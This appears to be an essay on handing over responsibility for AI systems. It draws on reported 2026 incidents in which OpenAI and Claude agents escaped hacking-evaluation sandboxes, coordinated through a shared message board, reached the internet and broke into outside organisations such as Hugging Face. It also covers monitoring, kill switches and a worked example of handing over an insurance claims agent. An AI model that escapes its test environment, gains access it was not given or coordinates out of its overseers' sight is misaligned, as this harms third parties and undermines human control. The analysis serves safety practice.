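Johannes Heidecke's departure as OpenAI's head of safety systems became public on 11 July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain would run safety systems for the time being and that the safety teams would come under Mia Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes this as a merger of safety and research under a new vice-president, and as the latest of many safety departures and team closures at the company. Chen (2026), in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reports that the separate post of Head of Preparedness remains.

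OpenAI's reason was that safety staff would influence decisions about models earlier. This is plausible, because a safety team inside the research department can hear about a risky training method while researchers are still choosing it, and will know why they chose it. A team outside the department may not see a model until it is nearly finished, when any objection means a delay.

The safety teams may lose independence. Someone who answers for both research progress and safety has to settle conflicts between them, and a safety lead may find it hard to oppose a project their boss wants to finish. Chris Aujard was in a similar position at the Post Office.

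The merger should give the safety teams more context, but they may lose some authority. How much they lose probably depends on whether Jain can take a disagreement to the Safety Advisory Group or the board without going through the research side. The answer isn't clear from the news reports or the published frameworks.

By mid-November, four months later, OpenAI did not appear to have announced a permanent head of safety systems. A British bank would normally have had to apply for approval of a permanent successor within 12 weeks. OpenAI faces no such deadline. An interim head who expects to hand over again soon may put off difficult decisions. Outsiders also don't know what Heidecke told Jain before leaving, or whether they worked side by side.

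The non-profit OpenAI Foundation says that Paul Christiano, who has evaluated frontier AI models for the US government, is joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter continues to chair the committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. A committee that keeps its chair while executives change can preserve some context, provided somebody has told its members what matters.

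### The Hugging Face incident, from first signs to explanation

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack by running them in computer environments that are supposed to be sealed off. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had got out of such a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What staff had found | What they did |
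|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no action |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found unauthorised administrator changes on an internal software server | They took the server offline and brought up a rebuilt one; evaluations restarted on 7 July |
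| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files | They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

On 27 June, the on-call staff knew which evaluation was behind the alert, and that its agents were using a shared server to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't say whether they also knew about the forbidden internet access that colleagues had seen a month earlier. If they didn't, their judgement is easier to understand, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, and an alert with a known source could have looked like the test working as intended. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

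It is less clear what they had the authority to stop. According to the report, they "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", which suggests that somebody else would have made the decision, though OpenAI doesn't say who. Its plan after the incident includes clarifying who may pause or end activity when a model misbehaves, so this probably wasn't clear enough in June. Someone who isn't sure they may stop an expensive test has a reason to conclude that it is harmless.

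The clearest failure was in telling leaders what responders had found. Responders had found the agents' message board by 27 June. But more than a week later, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or understand its importance, according to OpenAI. The on-call staff may have left it out of their notes, or they may have written it down and nobody read it. The leaders therefore dealt with a compromised server without knowing that agents had been cooperating through it, and evaluations restarted the next day. Had the leaders known, they might have waited longer.

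There seems to have been a similar gap on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. The companies made the connection when they compared evidence and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found.

Even after that, OpenAI had trouble stopping everything. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use. For those six days, that version was close to an orphaned system, because the people responsible for stopping it didn't know it was running.

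News of Heidecke's departure came out on the day the break-in at Hugging Face began, but the timing does not show that the leadership change played any part. Staff had missed the importance of the signs in May and June, before the change was public, and OpenAI's account of the alerts involves on-call responders and incident leaders, not the head of safety systems. A warning that reached Heidecke's office and waited because nobody had taken over his decisions might be evidence of a connection, but OpenAI's account describes nothing like this.

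### Anthropic and its testing partner

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

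The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until the review in July.

Anthropic made a statement about the network, and Irregular ran the environment that determined whether it was true. Either could have checked, but nobody did the equivalent of an air traffic controller's check after taking over a position. Anthropic lists several precautions that might have exposed the error, including testing every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs during them and reading more of the transcripts afterwards. When two organisations share a system, each can easily assume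 that the other has made such checks.

The models received the false information too. Their instructions were in effect a handover note with a mistake in it. Like the signed start-up papers at Texas City, they gave a false assurance on apparently good authority. Mythos 5, one of the three Claude models involved, reasoned at one point that its planned action would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself again that everything was simulated.

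Anthropic has since asked its partners to word such boundaries as orders. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false. This seems a good rule for human handovers too. "Do not lift the flood exclusion until the vendor confirms the fix" is safer for Tom than "the vendor is fixing the fault", which may be out of date by the time he reads it.

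Correct information alone would not have been enough, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. In the four days between, Irregular could have been running other tests on a similar setup without knowing about the fault. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

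Anthropic writes "we" for each of these decisions and doesn't say which position held responsibility for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from its account who had the authority to halt the tests, or who would take over that authority if that person left.

Anthropic says it is making the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. This is a good way to deal with the problem of many hands, because neither company can wait for the other to act. But Anthropic doesn't control Irregular's network, so accepting all the responsibility would leave it answerable for something it can't change without its partners' agreement.

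### What the two companies changed

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Plans to specify which teams must join a response and who decides what | Has asked outside testers to commit to a set of safety practices |
| Alerts | Pages staff at any hour about the most severe ones | Alerts a person when software blocks an action |
| Stopping | Expects staff to pause work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Lets software block the action and end the task at once |
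| Restarting | Decides case by case, under restrictions | Keeps some training environments paused until staff have reviewed them |

When staff were unsure whether there was a real problem on 27 June, the test apparently went on. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, that kind of doubt should stop a test within about an hour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that the teams that receive it must pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes.

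The rule still depends on what people count as a false alert. The June alert was accurate, because the activity was real and came from the evaluation. Someone applying the new rule strictly would have paused the test, but a tired person might call an alert false because they can explain it. Anthropic has had this problem in training, where some of its reviewers dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. Those environments stayed in use for too long as a result, and Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

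Both companies also rely on software to detect the problem. Much of OpenAI's monitoring consists of reading a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before acting, but Fortune points out that this text doesn't always reflect the model's real aims. If the software misses something, nobody is paged, so the 30 minutes don't start.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test to pass, since the engineers already knew what had happened. A fairer test came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The software flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to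 review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The September response was far better than the one in June. But it is only one case, and the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time. The response to an alert on a quiet weekend two years from now, with a different person on call, would be better evidence of whether the habit lasts.

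In November OpenAI announced a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. A job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case.
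2. Each time the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission.
3. If someone stops the job, Control Room withdraws the permission and the model produces nothing more for it.
4. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses its permission.

This would make a handoff easier, because a new person can stop a job without knowing how their predecessor built it. It could also reveal forgotten systems, since a job that hasn't registered gets no output.

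But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring software triggers the stop. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because on-call staff thought the test could continue. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often staff use the system or how many interventions followed false alerts.

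Anthropic relies less on a person's decision. Its new software watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts somebody. The person on call doesn't need authority or context for the first step, but the software will sometimes end a harmless test. OpenAI also plans to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages don't respond.

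The practices for outside testers also address the misunderstanding. Partners should check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, state which targets and actions are in scope, and monitor each run so they can end it if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic says it follows the same practices. They make it less likely that each company will assume the other has checked the environment, although they don't require the two to confirm it with each other.

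Neither company describes how one person on call passes an open alert to the next. OpenAI's round-the-clock paging presumably needs a rota, with a handoff at every change of shift. Google's incident commanders ask a question aloud when they hand over, and the missing message board is a good reason to do something similar. If a responder finds agents cooperating at 6 a.m. and goes home at 7, the person who takes over needs to be told, even if nobody stopped the test.

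In April 2026, before it knew of the incidents, Anthropic also began temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, which is a sensible rule because it stops people leaving a job half done. Anthropic doesn't describe who looked after the work they left behind, but it paused most new product features, so there was less to hand over. The effort still missed evaluations run by outside companies, where the July review found the trouble.

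### Checking the companies' accounts

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Their admissions are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a warning that its own staff misjudged, and Hugging Face's records support part of OpenAI's timeline. The omissions are harder to interpret. OpenAI does not say who received the advice of 27 June. It worked with outside lawyers during its response, and they would have had good reason to leave the name out, but the person may also not have mattered much.

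The outside reviews have mostly concerned questions other than handoffs. OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. Anthropic is also planning a review with METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes discussions with employees, so the assessors could ask new members of the on-call rota what their predecessors told them. They could also page one of those people without warning, ask them to stop a harmless job, and check the next morning whether the following shift had heard about it.

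## A handoff procedure for an AI system, worked through

An insurer may replace the owner of a system only once in three years, so it helps to have a procedure ready.

The example below is invented, including all its figures. Tom's insurer has replaced its old claims system with an AI agent that reads each claim and either pays it or refers it to a human handler. Tom is the accountable owner. On Monday 6 September he gives four weeks' notice, so his last day is Friday 1 October. Nadia, who runs a team of handlers, will succeed him. She would take on the following:

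- The agent receives 400 claims a day between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. It settles 300 of them, about 30 an hour, and refers the rest.
- It must refer any claim above £1,500. Its average payment is £400.
- Handlers checked 500 of last month's settlements and found 10 wrong. At that rate of 2%, the agent makes about six mistakes a day.
- It has two open problems. It sometimes mistakes a repair estimate for a final bill. It also doesn't record the bank's confirmations during a pause, so claims it approved in the previous hour look unpaid when it restarts.
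- Three decisions are pending: whether to raise the limit to £2,500, whether to let the agent reject claims, and whether to accept the supplier's new model version, due on Tuesday 12 October.

### 12 October, if only the name changes

Suppose the insurer just replaces Tom's name with Nadia's in its register. Nothing goes wrong for six working days.

| Time | What happens | What Nadia lacks |
|---|---|---|
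| 6:00 | The supplier installs the new version, having emailed Tom a week earlier to ask for objections | The supplier's notices |
| 8:00 | The agent starts work and wrongly pays on an estimate in one settlement out of five | The 200 old claims Tom used for testing new versions |
| 10:00 | A handler notices and rings Tom's old number | Colleagues who know whom to call |
| 10:40 | The handler finds Nadia, whose account can view the agent but not pause it | Access |
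| 11:15 | The supplier won't stop the agent for her because the contract names Tom | Recognition by the supplier |
| 13:00 | IT gives her access and she pauses the agent | |
| 15:00 | The supplier restores the old version. Nadia restarts the agent, which pays 30 claims a second time | Knowledge of what a restart does |

The new version makes six wrong payments an hour, so it makes 12 before the handler notices and another 18 during the three-hour delay before Nadia can stop it. The restart adds 30, so it does more damage than the delay. At £400 each, the 48 wrong payments after 10 a.m. cost £19,200.

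### Google's review before taking over a service

The closest published model for this kind of handoff comes from Google, whose site reliability engineers often take over a service permanently from the developers who built it. They accept responsibility only after a production readiness review, which Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes in stages:

1. One to three engineers agree a reliability target, a timetable and a training plan with the developers.
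2. They study the service's design and recent incidents, using a checklist written for that service. One sample question is whether an update affects too much of the system at once.
3. Both teams fix the most important weaknesses.
4. The reviewers train the rest of their team, usually with the developers' help.
5. The developers hand over operations, control of changes and access rights step by step, and stay available to advise for a while.

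The new owners therefore inspect the service and have it repaired before they accept it. This account comes from Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which describes only Google's own practice and doesn't include a comparison with services that skipped the review. It may also be out of date, since Google has announced a completely rewritten edition.

For a single owner with four weeks' notice, a shorter procedure could look like this:

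| Step | When | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| List the owner's decisions | Week 1 | Judgement alone |
| Write the context file | Week 1 | British financial rules, inquiries, hospital studies of structured handoffs such as I-PASS |
| Move powers and access | Weeks 1–2 | European law, voluntary American guidance, theory |
| Work side by side | Weeks 2–3 | Observation of mission control, Google's account of its training |
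| Stop and restore the agent | Weeks 2 and 3 | Google's account of its drills; requiring one at each change of owner is judgement |
| Accept responsibility | 27 September | Observation of control rooms, air traffic rules |
| Tell everyone who may need to call | 27 September | Observation of control rooms |
| Remove the old access | 27 September and 1 October | Judgement alone |
| Review | 27 October | Judgement alone |

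### The decisions and the context file

Tom begins with the decisions because they determine what Nadia needs to know and which accounts she needs. His job description lists five, but he finds 14 by going through a year of his calendar, his sent mail and the agent's change log. For each, he notes how quickly it must be made, who else must agree, and which account or signature it requires. He also discovers that nobody approves the monthly payment total, because he and finance each thought the other did.

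The context file can then be short. These are some of its entries:

| Heading | Tom's entry |
|---|---|
| State | 2% of settlements were wrong last month, in a sample of 500. |
| Reasons for settings | The limit is £1,500 because my team could check everything above that. I never tested another figure. |
| Known failures | Do not delete the instruction about estimates. It looks redundant, but mistakes doubled when I removed it in May. |
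| Open promises | Customers of one broker get a human handler until 31 December. I agreed this by phone. |
| Doubts | I suspect the agent pays less to people who describe the damage briefly. I haven't checked. |

Nadia needs the last entry most, but Tom will be tempted to leave it out because a lawyer could use it against him. If the insurer also wants a signed handover certificate, as British financial regulation suggests for senior managers, it can attach the file to it.

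Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a learning checklist, used by the company's search engineers, that would make a good second page. The checklist covers the experts on each component, the documents to read and what a newcomer must know before moving on, followed by questions for the newcomer to answer. It leaves out step-by-step procedures, so it goes out of date more slowly. Tom might ask Nadia which claims look unpaid after a pause. If she can't answer, either she hasn't read the file or he hasn't explained it properly.

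The search team also asks newcomers to rewrite one or two of the most outdated sections, and an expert then checks their work. Nadia could rewrite the pages about the supplier, and Tom would see from her draft what she had misunderstood, much as a doctor does when a colleague repeats the plan aloud.

### Moving the powers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for the people who manage these risks to be "empowered, responsible, and trained", which roughly matches authority, responsibility and ability. Its provision Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use, and for responsibilities that people have been assigned and understand.

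The framework has no provision for passing those responsibilities to a successor. Tom's insurer could meet Manage 2.4 in September and no longer meet it in October after changing only the owner. NIST is revising the framework, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) lists a separate document on controls for securing AI agents.

Nadia can confirm that she has each power by using it once:

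- Stopping. She pauses a test copy from her own account.
- Rollback. She restores last month's instructions and settings. Only the supplier can restore an old model version, so she asks its engineers to show her that they can.
- Budget. She approves a real invoice and gets permission to pay for overtime. Stopping the agent sends 300 more claims a day to the handlers. At 15 minutes each, that is 75 hours of work, or ten extra people. An owner who can't pay for them will hesitate to press the button.
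- Supplier contact. The supplier confirms in writing that it will act on her instructions, and she tries its night number.
- Escalation. She finds out who can overrule her, and whom to call if she thinks they are wrong.

NIST's *Manage*, a page of suggested actions, recommends reviewing the thresholds at which an organisation bypasses or deactivates a system. Tom's rule has been to pause the agent when it "looks wrong", which works only for someone with his experience. He and Nadia replace it with a daily check of the first 50 settlements, with a pause if five or more are wrong. At the usual error rate of 2%, chance alone would trigger a pause about once in 300 working days. If the error rate rose to 20%, as it does on 12 October, the check would catch it 98% of the time. Somebody has to check the settlements as they come in, because by the end of the day the money has already gone.

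Google suggests giving trainees access in tiers, starting with read-only access and adding permission to make changes as they complete the checklist. Nadia should still be able to pause the agent from the first day, before she can edit its instructions.

### Working side by side

In the second week the agent's alerts go to both of them. Tom deals with each one and explains his reasoning afterwards, when there is time. In the third week they swap, which Google calls reverse shadowing. The newcomer handles everything that comes in, while the experienced engineer diagnoses each problem independently, without changing anything, and helps if necessary.

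Tom remains accountable that week and can overrule Nadia, but he has to tell her when he does. If he quietly corrects a setting after she has gone home, she will think her own decision worked. They also compare their views on the pending decisions. Tom would raise the limit to £2,500. Nadia wouldn't, because her handlers have told her that claims just above £1,500 often involve a dispute with a builder, which Tom hadn't known.

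Two weeks in September won't include a winter storm. Google's engineers practice for rare events with a role-playing game called Wheel of Misfortune. One person describes a failure, often a real one from the past, another says what they would check and do, and the first says how the system would respond. Tom can use the game to take Nadia through last January's storm in under an hour. If she gets stuck because the instructions are unclear, they correct the instructions.

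### The stop-and-restore drill

Ben Treynor Sloss, who leads site reliability engineering at Google, told Murphy in *In Conversation* that after reaching a keyboard, the person making a repair still has to assess the situation correctly and do the right thing. Nadia's drill therefore runs from the first alert until the agent is working normally again.

She does it first on a test copy loaded with old claims, then a week later on the live agent, on a quiet afternoon with Tom beside her. Before each attempt, they both write down what they expect to happen. Google's search engineers do the same every quarter before deliberately damaging a spare part of their system, and they regularly find new bugs.

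| Stage | Test copy | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| From the alert to the decision to stop | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| From the decision to a complete stop | 16 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Sending new claims to handlers | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Marking recently approved claims as paid | 31 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Restarting and checking the first 20 settlements | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Total | 108 minutes | 65 minutes |

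The last stage can't go any faster, since the agent settles only 30 claims an hour. The cause of the 16 minutes is more worrying, because a pause needs a second person's approval and the software sends the request to Tom. From 2 October the request would go to a closed account, and Nadia couldn't get a pause approved. Saving 14 minutes prevents only one or two bad payments even on a day like 12 October, so the drill is mainly useful for finding obstacles like this one.

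NIST also suggests that organisations have a backup way to do the work, know what a shutdown does to connected systems, preserve records for later investigation, and set criteria for putting a system back into use. A drill can check these too. Nadia's criterion is that at least 19 of the first 20 settlements are right. This test is loose, but it would probably catch a fault affecting one settlement in five.

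A live drill delays about 30 customers by an hour, which seems acceptable for property claims. If the agent dispatched ambulances instead, Nadia should practise only on the copy, or have a backup running before the live drill.

### Acceptance and the month after it

At 9 a.m. on Monday 27 September, Nadia writes to Tom and to Martin, the manager they both report to: "I am now the accountable owner of the claims agent, including the decisions on its limit and its model version. Martin keeps the decision on whether it may reject claims." She answers for decisions made from that moment on. She also has to deal with the effects of earlier decisions, but she isn't to blame for them.

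Tom has five days left, so he can watch her first week in charge, as an air traffic controller stays to watch a colleague who has just taken over a position.

The same message goes to everyone who might need to stop the agent quickly, including the handlers, the complaints team, IT's night staff, the supplier and the bank. It gives a phone number that belongs to the post, so it can stay the same when Nadia leaves. A day later she asks two of these people who they would ring if the agent paid somebody twice. Tom's old number forwards to hers for three months in case anyone forgets.

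Tom loses the power to change the agent when Nadia accepts, and the rest of his access on 1 October. IT first looks for anything that depends on his accounts, such as the approval request. It then disables the accounts for two weeks before deleting them, so it can reverse the change if something stops working.

On 27 October, Nadia and Martin review what the handoff missed: which decisions she has made that weren't on the list, what she had to find out for herself, and who still asks for Tom. Thirty days is long enough to include one monthly error check but is otherwise arbitrary, and a second review after the first storm would make sense. By the 27 October review, Nadia has already turned down the supplier's new version. The notice reached her on 5 October, and she reran Tom's 200 test claims that afternoon.

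### When the incoming owner refuses

Nadia's acceptance means little if she can't refuse. Treynor Sloss says reliability engineers at Google may move to another team if a system is miserable to run. When too few remain, he hands the work back to the developers. The readiness review is meant to prevent this by showing everyone what the system is like before his engineers take it on. Disputes over his teams' decisions have reached the chief executive, and senior managers have always backed the engineers. He admits that other companies may not offer that support.

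It also helps that both sides agree on a reliability target in advance. If the target is 99.99% and the service falls below it, new launches stop until it recovers, except for urgent fixes, and nobody has to argue about whether the developers were careless. Tom's insurer could likewise require that, before a handoff, the new owner has stopped and restored the system from their own account, the supplier recognises them, and the error rate is below 3%. It is much easier for an employee to tell her manager that the supplier doesn't recognise her yet than that she thinks the system is badly run. The conditions also make it harder to refuse a handoff just to avoid work, because a refusal lapses once the conditions are met.

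Google can return a service to developers who still work there, but Tom is leaving. If Nadia hasn't accepted by 1 October, Martin should therefore become the accountable owner, and the agent's limit should be cut to £500 in the meantime. This keeps somebody in charge and gives Martin a reason to get the missing access arranged.

Returning a system to its developers can also cause problems. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* describes a data pipeline whose reliability engineers and developers stopped working well together after about ten years. Google disbanded the two reliability teams and gave the developers full responsibility for the pipeline, and the departing engineers' last job was to teach them to run it. The developers understood the system's internals better and fixed faults sooner, but there were problems while they learned the daily operations.

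### Sudden and hostile departures

If Tom leaves without notice, Nadia has to figure out the system alone. Google teaches this skill in a class called "Reverse Engineering a Production Service (without help from its owners)". In the class's scenario, the whole Google News team has vanished. The students trace a browser's request through Google's machines and map what they find. Halfway through, the instructors challenge them to find another way into the system, which shows that their first assumption was too narrow.

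Nadia could follow one claim from the customer's email to the bank payment in the same way, and then look for claims that arrive by other routes, such as a broker's upload page. The class works well at Google partly because its programs report which other programs they communicate with, but a supplier's agent may report much less. A map also won't show her Tom's reasons, so she should treat every odd setting as deliberate until she has evidence that it isn't.

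The agent can run with a lower limit while she learns. If 120 of its 300 daily settlements are above £500, cutting the limit to £500 adds 30 hours of work a day, enough for four handlers. The insurer could probably afford this for two weeks but not for six months.

When the person leaving is hostile, their access ends at the moment of dismissal, before the rest of the handoff. Nadia's own access has to work before then, even if only by an hour, or nobody will be able to stop the agent. She then follows the steps for a sudden departure and also replaces the agent's keys, reads the change log for the past few weeks and reruns the test claims. If Tom wrote a context file, she can use it as a list of things to check.

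Most people who leave angry are probably not saboteurs. Someone who feels badly treated by the company may refuse to write anything for its lawyers but still talk to a colleague they like, so it is worth asking them to, and paying for their time if they have already left. This advice is based only on judgement.

### One successor for fifty agents

Nadia's handoff takes about 80 hours of staff time. Fifty such handoffs would take 4,000 hours, more than two years of one person's work. After that, spending an hour a week on each of the fifty agents would take more than one person's full working week.

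Google reports that one of its teams can look after many services if they belong to the same product, use similar technology and come from one developer team or a few related ones. Fifty claims agents that one team built on one platform might be manageable for a successor with a couple of deputies, but fifty agents from nine departments would not be. When a team has too many services, Google prefers to split it rather than build a new one from scratch, so that both halves have experienced people.

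Suppose four of the 50 agents can make or refuse payments, 16 write to customers and 30 summarise documents. The first four get the full procedure. The next 16 get half a day each, enough for a one-page file, a test of the off switch and an acceptance. The other 30 get an expiry date and stop then unless somebody asks to keep them. This still takes 384 hours, or about ten weeks for one person, so the insurer should divide the agents among several people.

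A cap on workload would help keep the number down. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that Google limits its reliability engineers' operational work to half their time and sends any excess back to the developers until the load falls. An owner with too many agents could return some to the departments that use them, and those departments might discover they don't need them all.

### The cost, and the predecessor's mistakes

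At £45 an hour, Nadia's 80 hours cost £3,600. The name-only handoff cost £19,200 on one bad day, so the procedure pays for itself if it prevents such a day about once in every five handoffs. If the insurer could recover half of the money, the procedure would need to prevent such a day in nearly two of every five handoffs. The calculation leaves out the customers' trouble and any interest from a regulator. The figures are invented, but a company can put in its own. The full procedure isn't worth it for a system that couldn't lose more than a few hundred pounds before somebody noticed.

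Google's review takes much more work. Google says the original version took two or three engineers two or three quarters for each service, which is between one and just over two years of one person's work if they did it full time. Google later gave developers standard components with monitoring and controls built in, and one engineer could usually finish in a quarter. An insurer would probably save time in the same way if it built all its agents with the same pause button and the same kind of log.

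A more serious objection is that Nadia will pick up Tom's mistakes during three weeks beside him. As at a shift change, it probably helps if she studies the system before he explains it. A Google engineer who had looked after part of Google Maps for more than five years described a newcomer who asked to work out the system herself and have the team correct her. He thought the result was probably more accurate than the talk he would have given. This is one engineer's impression, but such an exercise can also show experienced staff where their knowledge is out of date.

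Tom's test claims need the same caution because they cover only the problems he thought of. Nadia could ask the complaints team for 50 more. She may also find it easier to reject his reasons once he has written them down. The £1,500 limit would stay in force after either kind of handoff, but only Tom could tell her that he never tested another figure.
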